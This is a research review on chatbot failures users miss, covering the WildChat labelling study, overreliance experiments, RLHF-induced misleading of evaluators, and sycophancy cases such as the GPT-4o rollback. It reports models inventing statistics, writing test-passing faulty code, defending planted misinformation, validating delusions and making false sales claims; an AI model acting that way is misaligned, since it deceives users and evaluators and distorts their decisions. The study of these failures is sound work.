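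WildChat contains 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, of which 478,498 are in English. Potts and Sudhof took the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and those tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and drew 100,000 at random from the rest. The sample therefore represents fairly ordinary use, but by people who were willing to have their chats published.

Potts and Sudhof each read 100 conversations and settled on eight patterns of invisible failure. Under their supervision, two AI models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then labelled 1,000 conversations for practice, compared their labels and refined the guidelines. In the final procedure, both models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tagged each turn for 63 possible signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. Opus read a short report of the tags, without the conversation itself,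 and decided whether the chatbot had failed and whether the user had reacted.

Three patterns were each more common than visible failures: the walkaway, described earlier, the "silent mismatch" and the "confidence trap". In a silent mismatch, the chatbot gives a plausible answer to something the user didn't ask. In a confidence trap, it states something false with certainty and the user accepts it. Silent mismatches were associated with creative writing, and confidence traps with factual subjects. A test set like OpenAI's, built from factual errors that users flagged, would contain few silent mismatches and would miss confidence traps as long as users believed the answers.

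The 62,557 failures are not all factual errors, so the resulting 63% failure rate isn't comparable with OpenAI's hallucination figures. Possible signs of trouble included unnecessarily long answers and answers given without first asking for clarification. The clarification tag alone applied to 39.5% of the original answers in a later sample of 2,000. Some users would have found a clarifying question more annoying than a reasonable guess.

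### How reliable the labels are

To test the labels, Potts and Sudhof compared Opus and GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. They report average agreement and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| What the labelling models read | Average agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Report of signals | 94% | 0.84 |
| Report and conversation | 91% | 0.77 |
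| Conversation only | 86% | 0.62 |

The best result comes from giving both models the same summary, which already combines their tags with Sonnet's, so it mostly measures whether they interpret the summary the same way. If the summary wrongly records a factual error, both models may label a sound conversation as a failure, and that would count as agreement.

The percentages also overstate agreement because they are averages over four yes-or-no decisions: whether a conversation was a visible failure, an invisible one, a mixed one or no failure. When the models choose different labels for a conversation, they still agree on two of the four decisions. The label-by-label figures imply that the models chose different labels for about 12% of conversations when they used the report and about 28% when they read only the conversations.

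Agreement was weaker on some of the judgements that matter most for finding invisible failures. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot, but only 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. AI labellers, like users, seem to recognise an open complaint more easily than an unchallenged mistake.

Even perfect agreement between two models wouldn't prove their labels right, because both could make the same mistakes. Potts and Sudhof report no comparison with labels from subject experts. They argue that the labelling models were far more capable than the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in WildChat, and so could reliably find those models' failures. They also point out that reviewing a single conversation thoroughly can take extensive research. These are good reasons to use AI labellers, but experts could still have checked a few hundred randomly chosen conversations.

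Walkaways are the least certain category. Someone who gets a usable recipe and someone who gives up both close the window. A walkaway requires an unmet goal, which the labelling models have to infer from the text. When Opus and GPT-5.4 read only the conversations, they agreed on whether one was a walkaway 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16. With the shared report, agreement rose to 91%, perhaps because the report included a tag for users who abandon a thread. A category as broad as the walkaway also makes it easy for Potts and Sudhof's seven specific patterns to fit over 99% of invisible failures, which they take as a sign of good coverage.

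When a labelling model wrongly marks a sound answer as a failure, the user will usually not have complained, so the mistake inflates the invisible share. If half of the 49,368 invisible failures were really sound conversations, that share would fall from 79% to 65%. Counting the failures that the labelling models missed would probably push it back up, because most of those would have drawn no complaint either. The exact figure of 79% is therefore doubtful, but the finding that most failures in the sample drew no written objection is fairly robust.

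### Users who wrote only once

The larger problem is that users wrote only once in 63% of conversations, where a failure is invisible almost by definition. Potts and Sudhof deny that these conversations account for most of the invisible failures, noting that 50% of failures in longer conversations were still invisible.

The paper's own numbers support the opposite conclusion. Users visibly reacted in 13,189 failed conversations, counting both visible and mixed failures. If these are half of the failures in longer conversations, the other half, also about 13,200, were invisible. That would leave about 36,000 invisible failures, almost three quarters of all invisible failures, in conversations where the user wrote only once.

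The 50% figure is a better measure of whether users object when they have the chance, but it also has problems. A failure in the last answer of a conversation gets no written reaction because nobody replies to it. Dissatisfied users, however, have a reason to write again, which makes visible failures more common in longer conversations. The figure is also more sensitive to labelling mistakes. If half of the answers labelled as invisible failures in longer conversations were actually sound, the invisible share would drop to a third.

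The labelling models also judged only what people wrote. On a product with rating buttons, a user could click thumbs down after a single answer without sending another message, so a company that combined those clicks with the text might detect more failures than the study implies. The increase would depend on how often dissatisfied users click, which the WildChat labels do not measure.

### The re-run with newer models

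Single-message conversations matter even more in the re-run with newer models, because Potts and Sudhof used only those. They collected new answers to 2,000 single-message prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. No user read these answers, so most of the remaining failures would have counted as invisible whether they were obvious or subtle.

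The fall in the failure rate from 41.7% to under 10% is evidence of progress, but its size is uncertain. The labelling models were no longer much stronger than the models under study, because Opus was now judging its own answers as well as those of comparable models. Opus could easily miss its own errors when they came from a false belief. The labelling models may also have marked harmless features of an answer as problems, which might partly offset the errors they missed. The tag for giving more than the user asked for applied to 17.2% of the original answers and 27.9% of Sonnet's, while the tag for drifting off topic fell from 3.7% to zero.

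The starting rate of 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main study. If about 36,000 of the 63,000 single-message conversations in the main sample contained failures, their failure rate was about 57%. Potts and Sudhof drew the 2,000 prompts at random from the single-message conversations in the 10,000 they had used to develop their labelling method, so a gap of 15 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The smaller set may have differed from the main sample, or the labelling may have been stricter in one of them.

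To learn whether newer models' failures are harder to notice, researchers would need conversations in which people use those models for real tasks and react to the answers. Potts and Sudhof recognise this, and expect that independent researchers will have difficulty obtaining a continuing supply. Companies with their own chatbots already have these conversations, and could have experts check a random sample and record how often the users had objected.

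## Why people miss confident and persuasive errors

Few users seem to object to wrong answers in chat logs, but researchers can't tell why from the logs alone. Experiments can help explain this because researchers know which answers are wrong and can change one feature of an answer at a time. Most of these experiments test lay users, who have no special knowledge of the subject. A lay user can compare an answer with what they already know, look for contradictions, judge how confident it sounds, or check a source.

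In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to think aloud while they answered factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. Its first reply was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the participant submitted the wrong answer. Average confidence in these nine answers was 6.15 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.97 when participants followed a correct first reply.

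Prior knowledge may not be enough to expose a mistake. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, but one participant judged the answer correct and discovered the mistake only after checking sources.

Contradictions are easier to catch because the user needs no outside knowledge. One ChatGPT reply contained the claims that Paris had hosted more Summer Olympics than Tokyo and that each city had hosted two. But a wrong answer can be consistent, and a contradiction is easy to overlook in a long technical answer.

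Tone and detail are poor guides to whether a chatbot is right. A person who doesn't know something often hesitates or stays vague, but a language model can produce a fluent, detailed paragraph even when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) argues that users therefore mistake fluent, detailed answers for reliable ones. One participant in a think-aloud study said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, the more they could rely on it.

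Checking a source brings in outside evidence, but it takes time. Participants overruled a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and had checked sources in seven of those cases. Questioning the chatbot again was much less useful. When Kim and colleagues had participants repeat the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, the participants submitted the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The lawyer in the Avianca case had used the same kind of check when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real.

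### The overreliance rate

The *overreliance rate* is the number of wrong outputs that users accept, divided by the number of wrong outputs they see. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong and users accept 40 of those, the rate is 80%. Dividing by all 1,000 answers would give 4%, but that figure would fall as the model became more accurate, even if users got no better at spotting errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues treat overreliance as a behavior rather than a feeling. A user in a hurry may distrust an answer and use it anyway. The opposite mistake, *underreliance*, is ignoring or rejecting sound help.

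A user can reject a wrong answer without noticing an error. Someone who ignores the AI and guesses at yes-or-no questions will reject about half of its wrong answers and about half of its correct ones. An overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers that users accept, is therefore hard to interpret without the acceptance rate for correct answers.

Kim and colleagues measured both in a larger experiment with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight two-choice questions using replies from a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants weren't told that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. Participants could open the sources but had agreed not to search the web themselves.

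| What came with Theta's answer | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones, probably because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Many participants would have picked the wrong option without any AI, so the 78.2% overstates Theta's influence. The differences between the rows are more informative. Explanations increased acceptance of both correct and wrong answers, while sources given without an explanation increased acceptance of correct answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones. People accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones only when Theta gave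 sources.

Explanations also made people less inclined to ask questions. After a wrong answer without an explanation, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask, compared with 28% when the wrong answer came with one. A company that searches its chatbot logs for signs of doubt would probably find fewer after adding explanations, even if the chatbot made just as many errors.

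A company might still have good reason to add explanations. If only 5% of Theta's answers had been wrong and people had accepted answers at the same rates, explanations would have raised the share of correct final answers from 65% to 75%. Most of the additional answers people accepted would have been correct, but people would also have been more likely to accept each wrong answer.

Participants usually accepted wrong answers even when the explanation obviously contradicted itself. One wrong reply claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Across the three self-contradictory explanations, participants accepted the wrong answer 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong explanations that were consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in replies to particular questions, so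 some of that difference may come from the questions.

Sources would probably have helped more if people had opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked still gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had sources but didn't click. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, which could explain part of the gap.

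### Users' confidence and the model's accuracy

Acceptance is a yes-or-no measure, so it can't show how sure people are. If a user gives a model's answers an average 90% chance of being right, but only 60% are right, the user is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of error in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Their 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the probability that each was correct. Participants did not see the model's own confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

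One of their measures, *expected calibration error*, sorts the estimates into bands by confidence and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were correct:

*calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − accuracy|*

Suppose a user gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right and 40 answers a 50% chance. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second are correct, the user's calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. For answers from GPT-3.5, participants' calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they thought they knew the topic well. The models' confidence was much closer to their accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference between people and models the *calibration gap*.

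A person can be too confident overall and still be good at telling which answers are more doubtful. Steyvers and colleagues measured this second ability by calculating how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

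The calibration figures would probably be smaller in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. Someone who expects an AI system to be right 90% of the time would greatly overestimate its accuracy on those questions, but could be about right on easier ones.

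In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations that varied in length and opened with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. They also trusted answers less when the wording expressed doubt.

When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from errors. This result comes from sorting existing responses, not from a trial of a chatbot that adjusts its wording. The matched wording also didn't help participants choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions, because most of them couldn't tell which other option was right. A user who doubts an answer but can't correct it might still look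 elsewhere or flag it.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why a model would sound more certain than its internal probabilities warrant. People prefer long, detailed explanations, so training on human preferences may encourage models to write them. A model that has already given an answer may also tend to generate text that supports it, much as people become more attached to a choice once they have made it.

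### Training on human approval

In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training small models on human approval made evaluators miss more of the models' errors. Some arguments included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, and the code was harder to read. Evaluators did not seem to be trying less hard, since they spent slightly longer on programs written after the training, at 558 seconds on average instead of 540.

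When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less. For programming, evaluators' confidence also became better calibrated. For question answering, part of the benefit arose because the training rewarded the choice of answer but not the argument for it. The arguments were therefore often unconvincing, and evaluators chose "I'm not sure", which counted as not accepting the answer.

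Later work cast serious doubt on the original training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model, which scored the answers during training, received none of the story text. A model trained this way had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

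Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two question-answering setups, with a newer model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer earned higher rewards at the expense of accuracy. When they used the newer model with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the 2024 result.

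Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so their work doesn't show how often people would accept errors from the corrected model. They also didn't retrain the programming model, although they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts. They still consider the underlying risk plausible. The 2024 experiment remains good evidence that people can miss more errors when a model's arguments become more persuasive, but it is weak evidence about how much ordinary training on approval causes this.

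### When users challenge a wrong answer

Users who suspect a mistake may still accept it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recruited 77 people from two universities to work with a chatbot based on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible misinformation and defend it if challenged. Participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task.

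For the summary and the trip, Liu and colleagues divided the number of false statements in a participant's final text by the number planted, which was 11 for the article and 20 for the trip. This isn't quite an overreliance rate as defined above, because the denominator includes errors the participant may never have seen. For example, someone who didn't ask about museum prices couldn't repeat a false one. A participant might also leave a false detail out of a summary to save space, without realising it was false. For the survival task, the researchers compared each person's rankings with and without the chatbot, then rescaled the differences relative to other participants.

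These scores are better for comparing people than for estimating how many errors users miss. Liu and colleagues used them to look for behaviour that accompanies overreliance. When planning the trip, participants with high scores pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those with low scores pasted less and sometimes edited what they pasted. People who relied less on the chatbot also tended to read the task carefully before they began. These patterns are tentative because the researchers picked them from 154 clusters of mouse and keyboard activity.

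In one pattern, nine participants paused during the survival task and then wrote to the chatbot, apparently because they had doubts. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Yet all nine belonged to groups with high overreliance. One participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". In a chat log, an objection followed by agreement could easily look like a misunderstanding that the chatbot had cleared up.

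Current AI systems are probably much better at this kind of persuasion than the chatbot in that study. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

Persuasion is not itself an error. A donor may be glad they gave, and a chatbot can talk someone out of a false belief. Changes in opinions and donations also don't show how readily people accept false statements of fact. But a more persuasive chatbot can argue away the doubts that might protect a user from its errors, which makes any remaining errors more dangerous.

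### Warnings, uncertainty and distrust

The simplest countermeasure is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review the evidence on such notices in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They focus on chatbots that speak for an organisation, such as an airline or a hospital, but found few direct studies of them and drew largely on experiments in other settings.

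Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three steps that many studies treat as one: realising that an answer may need checking, checking it, and deciding whether to use it. A user can fail at any of them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A customer could have checked the chatbot's answer there, but one who trusts the airline's own chatbot has little reason to do so.

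General warnings had little effect in the trials that Blanchard and colleagues describe. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu gave medical students the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" and found no effect on how they used its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them about as much as before.

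A trial by Bo, Wan and Anderson with 400 participants compared a disclaimer with highlighting words where the model's uncertainty was high, and with giving advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally failed to improve *appropriate reliance*, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some participants became more confident after making a poor choice. The disclaimer's result is perhaps unsurprising, because a disclaimer applies equally to every answer and so can't help anyone find the wrong one.

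More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them detect errors in three kinds of task. But an organisation can only describe weaknesses it already knows about, so the errors nobody has noticed are the hardest to warn about.

A chatbot could instead express more doubt when its own confidence is low, as in the analysis by Steyvers and colleagues. How well this works would depend on how accurate that confidence is. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that recent commercial models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Showing users this confidence could therefore reassure them about hard questions and worry them about easy ones. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates,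 so the approach may become more useful.

Making people more suspicious can also lead them to reject correct answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rejected about a third of the correct answers that came with neither an explanation nor sources. Some participants' scepticism had little to do with whether the answer was wrong. Twenty-eight wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no sources.

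### How far the experiments apply to ordinary use

Some features of these experiments probably make people look more gullible than they are. Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people get wrong, and barred participants from searching the web. The chatbot in the study by Liu and colleagues never admitted a planted error, whereas a real one might correct itself when challenged. Participants also had little to lose from a wrong answer about Brazil's population, while someone deciding whether two medicines are safe to take together has a much stronger reason to check.

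Other features of these experiments may make people look more careful than they usually are. Participants in the Theta experiment had to rate every reply, which might prompt more thought than a normal conversation. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgements, and during training they dismissed people who blindly agreed with the model. They kept 35 of the 45 evaluators they first hired for question answering. Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than in ordinary use of a good chatbot. A user who has received fifty sound answers in a row will probably be less alert to the next error than a participant whose AI system is wrong half the time.

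The experiments also used old models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Newer systems make fewer mistakes and provide sources more often. If the obvious mistakes disappear first, users may notice a smaller share of the rest, but none of the experiments tested this.

The direction of the effects is therefore more likely to hold for current chatbots than their size. Longer explanations probably still increase trust, and sources probably still help users who open them. But people's 78% acceptance rate for Theta's bare wrong answers can't be used as the overreliance rate of a current chatbot.

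## Sycophantic answers that users rate as good

A user who misses a factual error usually leaves no sign of it in the record. Sycophancy can distort the record further, because a user who enjoys being agreed with may click thumbs up. The failure then counts as a success, and a developer who trains models on ratings may reward it.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 pieces of personal advice, of which 100 are sycophantic. If users click thumbs up on 5% of the sound answers and 10% of the sycophantic ones, the company receives 55 thumbs up. If an update then doubles the sycophantic answers to 200 of the 1,000, the company receives 60. Errors that users don't notice can at worst reduce complaints to zero, whereas sycophancy can keep raising approval as the advice gets worse.

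Sycophancy is also harder to check than an invented court case. A reader can use a law library to find out whether *Varghese* exists, but there is no similar way to check whether somebody was right to stop speaking to their sister.

### Risky conversations on Claude.ai

Some of the best evidence from real use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, in which Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, and called this risk *disempowerment potential*. It covers more than sycophancy, including, for example, a chatbot writing every message in someone's courtship at their request. But sycophantic validation was the most common way conversations risked distorting beliefs.

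A small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For beliefs, leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected was mild, validating a questionable belief was moderate, and confirming a delusion was severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

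| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The risk is concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of use.

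These rates depend on Opus's judgement. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level unless the human chose "severe". The first screening step also dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe rating, which would make the measured rates somewhat too low.

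### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the baseline for all rated conversations, whether they concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so a general tendency to rate personal conversations highly probably doesn't explain it. But the analysis pools moderate and severe cases, so it can't show whether users rate severe cases higher than moderate ones.

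When a conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, ratings varied with the kind of distortion. Users who had adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them still gave more thumbs up than the baseline, but approval was well below the baseline when users seemed to have acted against their own values.

In one group of about 50 conversations, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages, lost money or faced legal trouble. Most still believed the theories. In another group of about 50, users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. They often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

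The ratings probably differ partly because a user who sends a misjudged message soon gets an angry reply, while a believer in a conspiracy can treat almost anything as further proof. But part of the difference follows from how Opus identified the cases. Signs of a false belief included grateful remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", while signs of a misjudged action included regret. Grateful users are more likely than regretful ones to click thumbs up.

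Sharma and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A rating covers a whole conversation, so a user might click thumbs up for a good cover letter in a chat that also flattered them about a quarrel. Users also didn't see an alternative reply, so the ratings can't show whether they would have preferred a franker one.

Actual harm appears in the data only if the user mentions it in the same conversation, so someone who sends a message Claude wrote, loses a friend and never returns to the chat would not be counted. In the main sample, Opus found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues consider these figures likely lower bounds.

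The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, but Claude's advice may not have gotten worse. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations may make up a larger share of what they rate. Users may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

### Experiments on sycophantic advice

Conversation logs can't show whether sycophancy causes approval, because people who seek agreement may also rate answers generously. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by randomly assigning advice in three experiments with 2,405 US participants.

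In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. They took the place of the person the forum had blamed, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the user's actions.

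The table shows the estimated effect of endorsement compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale. One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
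| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People therefore gave higher ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologise. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because participants already had firm views about them. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote a letter to the other person, and 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

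Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many seem to have mistaken agreement for an independent opinion, and the effects were stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective. Scepticism about AI offered little protection. Participants gave lower ratings to replies they thought an AI had written, but those replies affected their judgement about as much as identical ones they attributed to a person. A low rating therefore does not mean that the advice had little influence.

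Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as endorsements, so the experiments had no neutral condition. Without one, some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants who became surer they were right may have been correct.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released a sycophantic model in April 2025 partly because users had approved of it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which reached all users on 25 April. The updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

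OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a new reward in training, changed how the model used memory, and given it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift but didn't measure how much of the problem came from the ratings.

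Before the release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, the small number of people who tried the update seemed to like it. The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong decision.

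By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with ChatGPT. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. According to VentureBeat (2025), the rollback followed widespread reports that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions.

Users can recognise blatant sycophancy. Participants in the A/B tests saw only their own conversations, but the wider public could compare examples of ChatGPT's answers and notice that the praise was indiscriminate. A milder change might not have caused an outcry.

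OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and gave more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, and planned trials with volunteers before some releases. The company had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

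Training on human preferences doesn't have to favour sycophancy as strongly as raw ratings might. Sharma and colleagues tested a *preference model*, which scores answers during training, on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the preference model picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger sets of them. The share of disempowering answers among those picked barely changed as the sets grew. Anthropic had trained this preference model to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and it did little to either encourage or discourage disempowering answers. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next.

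### Whether users simply want agreement

Users may be right to rate these answers highly, and the researchers wrong to call them failures. A grieving person may want comfort more than analysis, and a busy one may be happy to let a chatbot decide how to word an email. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and point out that deference, such as a patient's to a doctor, isn't harmful in itself.

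In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version. They were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

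Users therefore do prefer agreement, but a company can't tell from a thumbs up whether the user liked the advice or how the conversation felt. It could at least ask about the two separately.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which those assigned a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal topics. Participants with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the neutral one. But they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), which ratings of the individual conversations would not have shown. This result came from an exploratory measure. The sycophantic group spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and the type of chatbot made no difference to emotional well-being.

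In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This supports the suspicion that criticism produced part of the effect in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Both sets of results can be right, though, since a person may become less willing to apologise without blaming the other side more.

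The objection is persuasive when a user wants comfort, but much weaker when a user asks whether they are in the wrong, because they learn nothing from a "no" they would have received whatever they had done. The participants who called an agreeable chatbot "objective" seem to have wanted an outside opinion and believed they had received one.

### Ratings after the outcome

Asking users to rate advice again once they know how things turned out can help separate good advice from pleasant advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this with 200 participants in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask a chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy. The chatbot had two versions, both trained on feedback from simulated customers. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other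 from ratings given after the customer had seen a simulated outcome.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two versions' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer either, but the later ratings differed by more than a point. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings had learned to make false claims, such as saying that a product had a feature it lacked, which is closer to salesmanship than to flattery. The models were also small, and the outcomes of few personal decisions are as easy to check as a television's resolution.

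Delayed ratings reveal a bad answer only if the user has since realised it was bad. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026), an analysis of Reddit discussions, quotes a user who had asked ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague. ChatGPT validated every suspicion and praised the user's bravery. The user later decided that they had been reading too much into things, and that following the advice would have escalated an imaginary conflict. A rating a week later might have recorded that failure, but would probably have missed the failures involving Claude users who still believed in their conspiracies, because those users would have had no reason to lower their ratings.

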